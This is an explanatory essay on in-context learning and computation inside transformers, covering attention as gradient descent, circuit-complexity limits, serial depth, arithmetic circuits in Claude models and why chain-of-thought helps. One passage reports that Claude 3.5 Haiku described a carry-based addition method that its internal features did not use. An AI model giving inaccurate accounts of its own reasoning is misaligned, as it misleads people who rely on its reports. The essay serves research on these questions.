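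### One attention layer as one step of gradient descent

A network with fixed weights can learn from examples if its layers carry out a learning algorithm on the numbers passing through them. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* that one simplified attention layer can carry out exactly one step of gradient descent, the method developers use to train neural networks.

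Suppose the prompt contains N pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) and the rule has the form y = wx, with one unknown weight w. This w belongs to the rule and is not one of the network's own weights. The squared error on the examples is

L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)²

Gradient descent works out how the error changes with w, then moves w a little in the direction that lowers the error. With η as the step size, one step gives

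w′ = w − (η/N) Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

The prediction for a new input q is w′q. Multiplying the whole line by q gives

w′q = wq − (η/N) Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)(xᵢq)

This form gives the prediction without a separate updated weight. It multiplies the error on each example by xᵢq, which measures how well that example's input matches the new input, and adds up the results.

An attention layer computes a sum of the same form. It derives a key and a value from each example and a query from the token it is working on. It multiplies the query by each key to get a match score, then adds up the values in proportion to their scores. Before adding, ordinary attention converts the scores into positive shares that add up to 1, a step called softmax that linear attention skips. If the network's weights make xᵢ the key, q the query and wxᵢ − yᵢ the value, and scale the total by η/N, linear attention produces the sum in the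 last equation.

Take the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a new input of 3, a starting weight of 0 and a step size of 0.4. Gradient descent proceeds as follows:

- The errors are 0 × 1 − 2 = −2 and 0 × 2 − 4 = −4.
- The gradient is (−2 × 1 − 4 × 2) / 2 = −5.
- The new weight is 0 − 0.4 × (−5) = 2.
- The prediction is 2 × 3 = 6.

The attention layer reaches the same answer by another route:

- The match scores are 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6.
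- The values are −2 and −4, so the weighted sum is −2 × 3 − 4 × 6 = −30.
- Scaling by 0.4 / 2 = 0.2 gives −6.
- A change of sign at the output gives 6.

If the prompt contained (1, 3) and (2, 6) instead, the same layer would answer 9 without any change to the network's weights.

The layer also updates the examples by subtracting the new weight's prediction from each answer. Here nothing is left over, because a step size of 0.4 happens to reach the right weight in one step. With a step size of 0.2, the first layer would reach a weight of only 1 and leave remainders of 1 and 2. A second layer would use those remainders to bring the weight to 1.5, and a third would bring it to 1.75. A stack of such layers therefore runs several steps of gradient descent within one pass.

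This proves only that suitable network weights exist. To see whether training finds them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random regression problems. Its predictions matched those of one step of gradient descent almost perfectly, and so did its weights after a simple rescaling. On inputs from a wider range than in training, its error grew in the same way as gradient descent's. Networks with several layers did better than plain gradient descent, and a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step described them well.

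The researchers call these networks mesa-optimizers, meaning trained networks that themselves run an optimisation process. Here, that process only reduces the squared error on the pairs in the prompt. The result is still unusually direct evidence of in-context computation, because the researchers identified the calculation in the weights as well as in the answers.

### Which algorithm the networks learn

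Deeper networks seem to use better methods than gradient descent. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek et al., 2022) compared trained transformers with several textbook methods for linear regression. One-layer networks behaved most like a single step of gradient descent, though the match was not very close. Networks with two to four layers behaved more like ridge regression, which fits the examples while keeping the coefficients small, and those with eight or more matched least squares.

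Akyürek and colleagues also looked for signs of the calculation inside a trained network by training a second, small network, called a probe, to read quantities from the first network's internal activity. The probe could recover a sum of products of inputs and outputs, which regression methods use early on, from around layer 7, and the coefficients themselves from around layer 12. A textbook method would compute them in the same order. A probe can find information that the network does not use, so this is weaker evidence than a match between weights, and they describe it as preliminary.

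One of their experiments connects these networks to the Bayesian account. They added noise to the outputs, so no number of examples could determine the function with certainty, and the best prediction was an average over all possible functions, weighted by their probability. Large trained networks came closest to this average at every noise level. The formula for choosing among known tasks therefore describes these networks too, if we treat each linear function as a task. Whether this counts as recognition or learning depends on how wide the range of candidates is. A model that chooses between nationality and occupation picks from a short list learned in training, while Garg and colleagues' network had to find functions far from any it had seen.

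In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) dispute that the networks use gradient descent and argue that they use a relative of Newton's method, which solves regression by repeatedly improving an estimate of an inverse. For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the least-squares weight is the sum of the products xy (10) divided by the sum of the squares of x (5), which is 2. If M is the current estimate of 1/5, the next estimate is 2M − 5M², and the weight is 10M. The table starts both methods at a weight of 1 and uses a step size of 0.2 for gradient descent.

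| Further steps | Gradient descent | Newton-like method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.875 |
| 3 | 1.875 | 1.992 |
| 4 | 1.9375 | 1.99997 |

Gradient descent halves the error at each step here, while the Newton-like method squares the relative error, so its error soon becomes far smaller. The difference grows when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, which slows gradient descent badly but adds only a few steps to the Newton-like method.

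Fu and colleagues read out a prediction after every layer of a trained transformer and compared its progress with gradient descent and a Newton-like method. Each middle layer improved the prediction by about as much as three Newton steps, and some layers by as much as hundreds of gradient steps. Uneven inputs also did not slow the transformer much. These results are strong evidence against plain gradient descent in these deeper networks. The evidence for the Newton-like method is less direct. Fu and colleagues prove that one layer can carry out one Newton step, but the trained middle layers each matched about three, so they cannot simply be following that construction. Fu and colleagues also note that later researchers found a variant of gradient descent that imitates the Newton-like method and converges as fast.

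Either method would support the argument for in-context computation, because both calculate a rule from the pairs in the prompt and could not work by looking up stored answers.

### From regression to language models

The regression experiments may be weak evidence about models trained on text. A network trained on nothing but regression problems can reduce its error only by getting better at regression, so it unsurprisingly learns a regression method. Predicting text takes many other skills, and text rarely contains long lists of inputs and outputs that follow one exact rule. Garg, Akyürek and their colleagues show that training can produce a learning algorithm inside a transformer, but they don't show that training on text does so.

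The link to gradient descent is also weakest in the small networks that most resemble real language models. Von Oswald and colleagues' main construction uses linear attention, and they found that a single layer of ordinary softmax attention could not match a gradient step. Two attention heads working in parallel can roughly cancel the distortion that softmax introduces. The construction also puts each input and its output into one token, whereas in text they are spread over many. When the researchers gave a two-layer network inputs and outputs as separate tokens, it appeared to use its first layer to combine each pair into one token and its second to take one gradient step. They expect their findings to explain only part of a complex process, but suggest that language models learn from examples through similar mechanisms.

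Tests of this on language models have produced conflicting results. Fu and colleagues report that Dai and colleagues (2023) found that language models given examples in a prompt behave much like models trained further on those examples by gradient descent. Shen and colleagues (2023) argued that real language models do not use gradient descent to learn from examples in a prompt. Similar behaviour would not show that they do, since different algorithms can make the same predictions.

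Wei and colleagues ran one test that resembles the regression work. They gave language models lists of numbers with meaningless labels, where a linear rule determined the correct label. A model can't solve this task by recognizing praise or by learning new names for familiar categories. Only large enough models did better than guessing. Their success is better evidence of task learning than the sentiment tests, but it doesn't show whether they calculated the rule by a method like those in the small networks or just compared each new list with similar ones in the prompt.

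## How much a model can calculate without writing steps

The small regression networks ran several steps of a learning algorithm in one pass by using successive layers. But a network cannot add layers when a problem gets longer. GPT-3 uses the same 96 layers whether it is adding two-digit or fifty-digit numbers. A person would take more steps for the longer sum, but a network can do that only by writing some of them down.

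### Serial and parallel work

The limit applies to operations that depend on one another. Adding up 1,000 numbers takes one person 999 steps. But 500 people could each add a pair, then 250 could add pairs of the results, and so on, reaching the total in ten rounds. Each layer of a transformer similarly processes every token of the prompt at the same time, with thousands of neurons for each token. Wider layers let the model do more operations at once, but it needs more layers to do more rounds of operations that depend on earlier results.

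Attention does not remove the limit that the number of layers places on sequential steps. If layer 20 forms a result at one token, later tokens can use it only from layer 21 upwards. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that a transformer can bring a result from a late layer back to an early one only by writing it down and reading it again. Meaningless filler tokens allow more parallel computation but no more sequential steps.

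The three researchers at Google DeepMind also estimated the longest chain of elementary operations that a model can run between one token and the next. Each operation takes at most two numbers, so a sum over 1,000 numbers counts as ten operations in a row. For Google's Gemma 3 models, their upper bounds range from 4,490 for the version with 1 billion weights to 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. Most of these operations are small parts of the arithmetic inside a layer, not steps of reasoning.

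The formula behind the bound is more informative. For the largest Gemma 3 model it is

11,322 + 20 × log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens in the context. If a problem becomes twice as long, the chain gains 20 operations, an increase of less than 0.2%, however many more dependent steps the problem needs.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, applied a related measure to open-weight models. They found that it mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. Longer chains of computation within a pass can therefore explain little of the increase in these models' mathematics scores, although newer models may use their depth better. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives an upper bound of 21,235 for one newer model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, at a length of 256,000 tokens. That figure comes from an automatic tool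 and a much longer context, so it is not directly comparable with the Gemma 3 bounds.

### What one pass can and cannot solve in theory

Computer scientists study the same limit with circuits. A circuit here is a loop-free network of simple gates that turns the bits of an input into a yes-or-no answer. Its depth is the length of the longest path through it. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that any problem a transformer can solve in one pass belongs to a class called TC⁰. Their proof assumes that the number of bits used for each number inside the transformer grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Real models are more restricted, with a fixed 16 or 32 bits per number.

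A problem belongs to TC⁰ if circuits of the following kind can solve it:

- The gates are AND, OR, NOT and threshold gates. A threshold gate counts the 1s among its inputs and checks whether there are at least, or at most, a certain number of them.
- The number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube.
- The depth stays the same for inputs of every length.

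Merrill and Sabharwal also require that a single program can construct the circuit for any input length using very little memory. Without this rule, someone could build a separate answer into the circuit for each length, and the class would contain problems that no program can solve.

Long addition belongs to TC⁰, even though carrying by hand goes column by column from right to left. In 2,647 + 1,358, the columns add up to 3, 9, 9 and 15, from left to right. A column receives a carry if some column to its right adds up to 10 or more and every column in between adds up to at least 9. A circuit can check this for all columns at once, because the test uses only the original digits. Here the units column produces a carry and the two 9s pass it on, so the answer is 4,005.

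Multiplication of two numbers also belongs to TC⁰. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect GPT-3 to fail at five-digit addition. A network with a fixed number of layers could in principle learn a method for it, but GPT-3 evidently had not.

Showing that one pass cannot solve a problem also requires proving that the problem lies outside TC⁰, and nobody has proved this for most candidates. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps no greater than a fixed power of the input's length. NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check that quickly, and #P contains the problems of counting such solutions. Theorists generally believe that all three classes include problems outside TC⁰, but they have not proved it. The table lists some of Merrill and Sabharwal's examples with the assumption each one needs.

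| Problem | Beyond one pass if |
|---|---|
| Can a set of simple if-then rules all hold together? | TC⁰ differs from P |
| Can a given grammar produce a given string? | TC⁰ differs from P |
| Can any choice of true and false values satisfy a logical formula? | TC⁰ differs from NP |
| What is the permanent of a matrix (a sum over all ways to pair its rows and columns)? | TC⁰ differs from #P |

Their list also includes AI planning in its general form, which needs no such assumption because theorists have proved that it lies outside TC⁰.

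Merrill and Sabharwal also list solving linear equations among the problems a model cannot solve in one pass, again on an unproved assumption. Even where the assumptions hold, the results apply only to inputs above some unknown size and mostly to exact answers. The network that Garg and colleagues trained found 20 unknown coefficients almost exactly in one pass, but this does not contradict the theory, because 20 is a small number and the answers were approximate. The theory also does not cover models that read back their own output.

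In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal also construct a transformer that can carry out any circuit of this kind if the prompt spells it out. So a network with fixed weights can, in principle, follow a procedure given only in its context. Their construction does not show that training on text produces such a network.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The theory does not establish which methods trained models use. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied this question in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a second model that imitates Haiku using 30 million "features", many of which become active in response to something a person can recognise, such as a number ending in 6. For a given prompt, they traced which features strengthened or weakened which others. They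 then tested the result by suppressing or inserting features in Haiku itself.

To find out what the arithmetic features respond to, they recorded each one's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. On 36 + 59, they found two paths that run side by side:

- One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92.
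- The other path finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair of endings, which activates a feature for a sum ending in 5.

The two results together give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. The model has memorised the sums of one-digit numbers but does not carry digits when it adds.

The rough estimate is three too low, but it still leads to the right answer. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so any estimate less than five away from the true sum is closest to the correct one. If the estimate were 88, the closest number ending in 5 would be 85, which is also the answer someone gets by forgetting to carry the 1. A network that never attempted column addition can therefore give an answer that looks like a missed carry. This weakens Brown and colleagues' interpretation of GPT-3's mistakes as failed attempts at the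 usual procedure, though the model is calculating something in both cases.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The features active when it gave its answer were the same as before and showed no sign of this method. The researchers think the model learned to describe addition from people's descriptions, but learned to add through a separate process. A model's account of its own method is therefore poor evidence of how it calculates.

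The feature for 6 + 9 also became active in texts that contain no sum. In one, a reference list cites volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the model must predict the year. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the 6 + 9 feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The same feature was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period of about 39 minutes started at minute 6.

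These interventions are strong evidence for reading (a), in which the network forms intermediate results and the answer depends on them. However, they cover few prompts. Lindsey and colleagues write that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those. The examples show that one model has such mechanisms, but not how often it uses them.

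### A bag of heuristics and a helix

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found a similar combination of partial results in four other models: Pythia, GPT-J and two versions of Meta's Llama3. Their prompts were bare problems such as "226 − 68 =", with each number a single token. To find which parts of the network affected the answer, they replaced one part's activity with its activity on a different problem, such as 21 + 17, and measured how much the probabilities of the two answers changed.

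When the 8-billion-weight Llama3 solved arithmetic problems, a few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the last token, and neurons in the second half of the network produced the answer. The identified parts accounted for 96% of the model's performance on these problems. In each of the later layers, about 200 neurons, or 1.5% of the layer's total, were enough.

Many of these neurons follow simple rules. One is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and makes answers in that range more likely. A single rule of this kind can't identify the answer to 226 − 68, but several together can. Suppose one neuron makes results from 150 to 180 more likely, a second does the same for results ending in 8, and a third for results below 165. Only the correct answer, 158, fits all three rules.

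Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type of rule. They call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models neither run a robust algorithm nor recall stored answers. Their standard for a match was fairly loose, requiring only a 60% overlap between the problems that activated a neuron and those the rule covered. They identified the relevant parts of the network using only problems the models had solved, so this analysis explains the models' successes better than their mistakes.

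In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers along a generalised helix, a curve like a spiral staircase. The height corresponds to the size of the number, and the direction corresponds to its position in a repeating cycle.

A clock with ten hours shows how directions can be used for addition. Each hour is a turn of 36°, so 6 is at 216° and 9 is at 324°. The two angles add up to 540°, which is one full turn and another 180°, and 180° is the position of 5. A network can combine two angles with multiplication and addition alone, because

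cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

and a similar formula gives the sine. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by combining the helices of the two numbers in this way, and they call the method the "Clock" algorithm. Their experiments show that the helix strongly affects the models' answers in addition and subtraction. It also plays a part in multiplication and division.

The helix and the bag of heuristics may be two descriptions of the same process. The helix's cycle of ten would give the last digit and its height a rough size, much like the two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A neuron active for results ending in 8 could be responding to a position on the cycle. Nikankin and colleagues similarly accept earlier findings of such cycles but consider them one part of a more complex mechanism.

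### Whether partial rules make a general procedure

School addition relies on memorised facts too, but it combines them by a step that it repeats for each column, however many there are.

Claude 3.5 Haiku's method for adding 36 and 59 has no step that the model could repeat for longer numbers. Estimating a two-digit sum to within five is easy, but the same precision for a sum near a million would require an estimate accurate to about one part in 200,000. Cycles have a similar weakness. A cycle of length ten cannot distinguish 95 from 105, so the network needs some other source for the rest of the number.

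But within a limited range, partial rules can be as reliable as an algorithm. If the estimate is always close enough and the last digit is always right, the model will get every two-digit sum right, including any absent from its training data. Such a model would satisfy reading (a) but not reading (b), a case that arguments about benchmark scores often overlook.

Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the 6 + 9 feature in sums, citations and tables. The feature therefore generalizes across kinds of text, but this is not evidence that the method works for longer problems.

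The transformer architecture does not force a model to add by rough estimation. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a small transformer to add six-digit numbers accurately and worked out the algorithms it used. They then copied it into a larger network and trained that network mainly on subtraction. The larger network reused the copied parts for both operations. Their results are evidence only for numbers of up to six digits. Ordinary text probably contains too few long sums for training to favour a more accurate method than estimation.

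### Keeping track of changes

Some problems are harder to split into parallel parts than addition. Suppose five cups each hide a different object, one of them a coin, and a text describes a long series of swaps. Finding where the coin ends up seems to require knowing its position after every swap. Theorists believe that the general version of this problem, with at least five objects, lies outside TC⁰, though this too is unproved.

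A network can still handle a very long series of swaps in a few layers. Two successive swaps equal one rearrangement, so a network could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Eight swaps would take three rounds and a million would take twenty. A fixed number of layers would eventually be too few, but only for series far longer than those in any ordinary test. If a large model loses track after a dozen swaps, it is probably because it has not learned this method.

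In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), Li, Guo and Andreas trained language models to predict the final position of each object after a series of rearrangements. Models with different sizes, architectures and earlier training consistently learned one of two mechanisms. This regularity is evidence that state tracking in language models is not an illusion. But the models were trained on this task, so the experiment shows what transformers can learn but not what they learn from ordinary text.

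Results from models without such training are mixed. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tested models on texts about boxes whose contents change. Llama-3.1-70B did well on texts with several changes, and two smaller models had some success on texts with a single change.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) divides the task into four levels of difficulty:

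1. A variable receives a value once and keeps it.
2. A later value can replace an earlier one.
3. The new value can depend on the old one, as when someone flips a switch without looking at it.
4. The value can change in any way, provided there is only a finite number of possible states.

No pretrained model in the study, including closed frontier models, reliably solved the third level. The TC⁰ limit cannot explain a failure to follow a switch, because a fixed-depth circuit can solve this task by counting the flips and checking whether the total is odd. The paper also proves that some second-level problems are outside the class on which transformers are thought to handle longer inputs than in training. These results suggest that learning a method that works at every length is a more immediate obstacle than the number of layers.

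### Chains of facts and sums inside one pass

Answering a question that combines two facts also requires finding one result before the other. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". Features for Texas were active while the model produced this answer, although the prompt does not mention Texas. When the researchers replaced them with features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". They also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin that operated alongside the two-step path.

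Shortcuts like this can raise scores without the model combining any facts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues discuss a question about the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may have seen her name and "United States" together so often that it can guess the answer without knowing the year. Yang and colleagues therefore removed questions where the name in the question and the answer might have appeared together in the training data.

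*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) ran an even stricter test by training models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts, so the models could not have seen the combined answer anywhere. Without written steps, the models failed to combine two invented facts, but they could succeed in combining an invented fact with a real one. These successes are clear evidence of a calculation inside the network, although the failures show that a model can learn two facts and still be unable to use them together in one pass.

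The best evidence on more recent models comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., Anthropic, July 2026). For each token in the vocabulary, the researchers identified a pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later. This let them look for words that a model was not about to write. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the pattern for "spider" appeared in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

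The researchers repeated the test on 50 two-step questions, each time swapping the unwritten intermediate result for another of the same kind. The answer changed to match the new result in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These figures are success rates for the swap. The models' accuracy was close to perfect on the unaltered questions.

The swap might change the answer directly if the pattern for "spider" already contains some of the pattern for "8". To check this, Gurnee and colleagues compared swaps of the intermediate result with swaps of the answer. Swaps of the intermediate result took effect about 17% earlier in the network, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then finds the number of legs.

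Their clearest example of serial calculation is the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which Opus 4.5 answered correctly with 49. The three results reached the top of the ranking in the order the problem requires: 21 about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 about 8 percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers. Interventions at these depths confirmed that the calculation depended on them.

A modern model can evidently do more in one pass than GPT-3, which usually failed bracketed problems with only two operations on one-digit numbers. But the three operations in this problem took up much of the last third of the network. If other operations need similar depth, a model can do a handful of dependent operations in one pass, but not dozens. This is a rough inference from a single problem, and a model might do some operations earlier or overlap them.

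The models could also calculate while writing about something else. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about an old painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the pattern for "nine" appeared in the intermediate layers and the pattern for "seven" in later ones, though the copied sentence could not have supplied either number.

The method covers only concepts that fit into one token. Swaps of number words often failed, perhaps because the models handle small numbers in some other form. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiments on Claude because they have no access to its weights, but *J-Space*, a post on the Hugging Face website, reproduces a small example with an open model.

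Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the most active patterns of this kind throughout the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5. The model could still judge whether a text was positive or negative and find answers in a passage, but its accuracy on the two-step questions fell to almost zero. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, suppression hurt performance much more when the model had to answer immediately than when it could write out its steps. The researchers suggest this is because written steps hold intermediate results that the network would otherwise have to keep in its internal activity.

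## What written steps add, and whether the answer depends on them

When a model writes down an intermediate result, the next pass can use it from the first layer onwards. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, describe this as resetting the result's depth to zero. A number that took nearly all the layers to work out becomes an input that the whole network can use for further computation.

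*Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) called such text a scratchpad and tested it on long addition. To add 29 and 57, the models wrote that 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 carried, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8 with 0 carried, and finally the answer, 86. The carry, which GPT-3 often missed, was now in the text, where the model could read it on its next pass. The researchers trained models with between 2 million and 1 billion weights on 100,000 sums of numbers with up to eight digits. Above a certain size, models with a scratchpad solved new sums of this length, while models trained only on questions and answers failed even at the largest size.

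Nye and colleagues suggest that writing out steps also stops small errors from building up. Inside a network, a carry might be a value close to 1 that drifts a little with every further operation, whereas a written carry is exactly 1 or 0. If the model writes a wrong token, though, later steps will build on it.

Scratchpads sometimes helped models that had not been trained to use them. With four worked examples in the prompt, a model with 137 billion weights evaluated 20.1% of polynomials correctly using a scratchpad and 8.8% without one. On short artificial computer programs, the same approach raised its score from 11% to 26.5%. The second gain depended on a relaxed scoring rule. The model kept writing the final value under the wrong variable name, and Nye and colleagues chose to accept these answers. Under the original rule, the score with a scratchpad would have been about zero.

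### Chain-of-thought prompting

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to word problems. The prompt included eight example problems with the reasoning written out in ordinary sentences. The table compares this with a prompt containing eight examples that gave only the answers. MultiArith and GSM8K require several operations per problem, while the first three sets need only one or two. The OpenAI model is text-davinci-002.

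| Problem set | OpenAI, answer only | OpenAI, with steps | PaLM, answer only | PaLM, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingleOp | 90.9% | 88.8% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| AddSub | 83.3% | 81.3% | 93.9% | 91.9% |
| SingleEq | 82.7% | 86.6% | 86.5% | 92.3% |
| MultiArith | 33.8% | 91.7% | 42.2% | 94.7% |
| GSM8K | 15.6% | 46.9% | 17.9% | 56.9% |

Writing out steps made little difference on easy problems but greatly improved results on harder ones, as we would expect if the steps let the model do operations that depend on one another. Small models did not benefit. An OpenAI model with 6.7 billion weights scored 4.0% on GSM8K without steps and 2.4% with them, and Wei and colleagues found that small models tended to produce fluent but illogical reasoning.

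To check how many of the remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes, the researchers ran every equation a model wrote through a calculator. PaLM's score on GSM8K rose only from 56.9% to 58.6%, so most of its errors were in deciding what to calculate.

The examples may not have taught the models to reason, any more than fifty sums taught GPT-3 to add. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) used no examples and began the model's answer with "Let's think step by step". On MultiArith, text-davinci-002 scored 17.7% without this sentence and 78.7% with it. On GSM8K, the sentence raised its score from 10.4% to 40.7%. Eight examples without steps gave only 33.8% on MultiArith and 15.6% on GSM8K. The ability to write useful steps was evidently already in the weights, and the sentence was enough to bring it out, although eight examples with steps gave higher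 scores.

Some gains in that study came from the format of the answer. One task describes people who flip a coin or leave it alone, and asks whether the coin is still heads up. Without steps the model scored 12.8%, far worse than guessing between yes and no. When Kojima and colleagues asked for the answer with a plainer phrase, the model scored 53.8% without steps and 87.8% with them. The steps clearly helped, but by much less than in the first comparison. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require combining facts, the apparent gain from 12.7% to 54.8% disappeared with the plainer phrase.

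### Equations, dots and late explanations

A chain of thought changes several things at once. It gives the model more passes before it answers, it makes the model write down the equation, and it may bring relevant knowledge to the surface. Wei and colleagues tested these explanations separately with three other kinds of prompt:

- The model wrote only an equation before the answer.
- The model wrote only dots, as many as there were characters in the equation.
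- The model gave its answer first and the reasoning afterwards.

The table gives the results for LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion weights. MAWPS is a collection of mostly easy word problems that includes the first four sets above. In the last-letter task, the model must give the final letters of two words, so the answer for "Lady Gaga" is "ya".

| Prompt | GSM8K | MAWPS | Last letters | Coin flips |
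|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5% | 43.2% | 5.8% | 49.0% |
| Full chain of thought | 14.3% | 57.9% | 77.5% | 99.6% |
| Equation only | 5.4% | 50.1% | not tested | not tested |
| Dots only | 6.4% | 41.3% | 7.2% | 50.7% |
| Reasoning after the answer | 6.1% | 43.6% | 0.0% | 50.2% |

Reasoning written after the answer did not help, even though the examples in the prompt contained the same sentences. The benefit therefore comes from text the model writes before it answers, not from seeing explanations in the prompt.

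Equations helped with the easy problems but not with GSM8K. Wei and colleagues think its questions are too hard to translate into an equation in one step. In one question, Mike scores 4 points in 20 minutes of ping pong and 25% more in the next 20. The model wrote "(4 + 20 * 0.25) = 6". The equation wrongly takes a quarter of the minutes instead of the points. It happens to equal 9, the right answer, but the model also got the arithmetic wrong. When it wrote full sentences, the model calculated 4 × 1.25 = 5 for the second 20 minutes and added the two scores.

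If extra computation alone explained the gains, filler tokens such as dots would have helped, but they did not. Li and colleagues explain this failure in terms of depth, since a dot carries no intermediate value and so cannot reset the depth of a computation. But the test is not conclusive. The dots matched the length of an equation, which is much shorter than a full chain of thought, so the model had fewer extra passes with dots than with sentences. LaMDA's ordinary training also would not have taught it to use dots for parallel calculation, and a model trained to do so might do better.

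### Which tasks gain

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) compared answers with and without written steps for 14 language models on 20 datasets, and combined this with results from earlier papers. Steps produced large gains mainly in mathematics, logic and other symbolic tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects, they made almost no difference unless the question or the response contained an equals sign.

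This pattern supports the view that written steps serve as working memory. A model that has learned a historical date can usually state it immediately, but multiplying 47 by 36 requires partial products that have to be kept somewhere. The researchers attribute much of the gain to better execution of symbolic operations, and note that a dedicated solver still executes them better than a model that writes out steps.

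### A ball under five cups

Suppose a ball lies under the second of five cups, and somebody swaps the cups in positions 2 and 4, then 1 and 3, then 4 and 5, 2 and 3, 1 and 5, 2 and 4, 1 and 3, and finally 3 and 5. A model that writes steps can note the ball's position after each swap:

| Swap | Positions swapped | Ball is now at |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 and 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 and 5 | 5 |
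| 4 | 2 and 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 1 and 5 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 and 4 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 and 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 3 and 5 | 5 |

Each line takes little work because the model handles only one swap at a time. It reads the last position it wrote, finds the next swap in the question, and checks whether that swap moves the ball. The thousandth line would be no harder than the first, provided the model still finds the right swap.

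Without written steps, the network can save layers by combining neighbouring swaps in rounds, but then it cannot follow the ball alone. When it combines swaps 5 and 6, it does not yet know where the ball will be by then, so it has to record where each of the five positions would end up:

| Swaps combined | From 1 | From 2 | From 3 | From 4 | From 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
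| 3–4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 5–6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 7–8 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 1–4 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 5–8 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 1–8 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The first four rows form one round, the next two a second and the last row a third. A ball that starts at 2 ends at 5, as before. This method is much less natural than following the ball, and a model would have to learn it from text that almost never contains it written out.

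Li and colleagues trained small transformers on a version of this problem in which each item in the series rearranges all five positions. The models learned the task well with written steps, but without them accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, the rate expected from guessing one of five positions.

The models with steps also got more information in training, because each example included all the partial results. Li and colleagues controlled for this with a third set of models, which learned to output the same partial results, one for each item in the series, but never took them as input. These models still failed, so the steps helped because the models used the partial results as input.

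The experiments also covered repeated squaring, in which a number is squared and divided by a prime, and the remainder becomes the next number to square. A single-layer transformer could do this with written steps. The researchers counted a chain as correct only if the model predicted every token correctly, but they showed it the correct earlier tokens at each prediction. This is easier than having to continue from its own mistakes.

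In the study by Kojima and colleagues, text-davinci-002 was tested on a simpler version of the task, described in words, in which people exchange three objects. It scored 31.3% without written steps, about what guessing would give, and 52.4% with them, still far below what a reliable procedure would score.

### How many steps are enough

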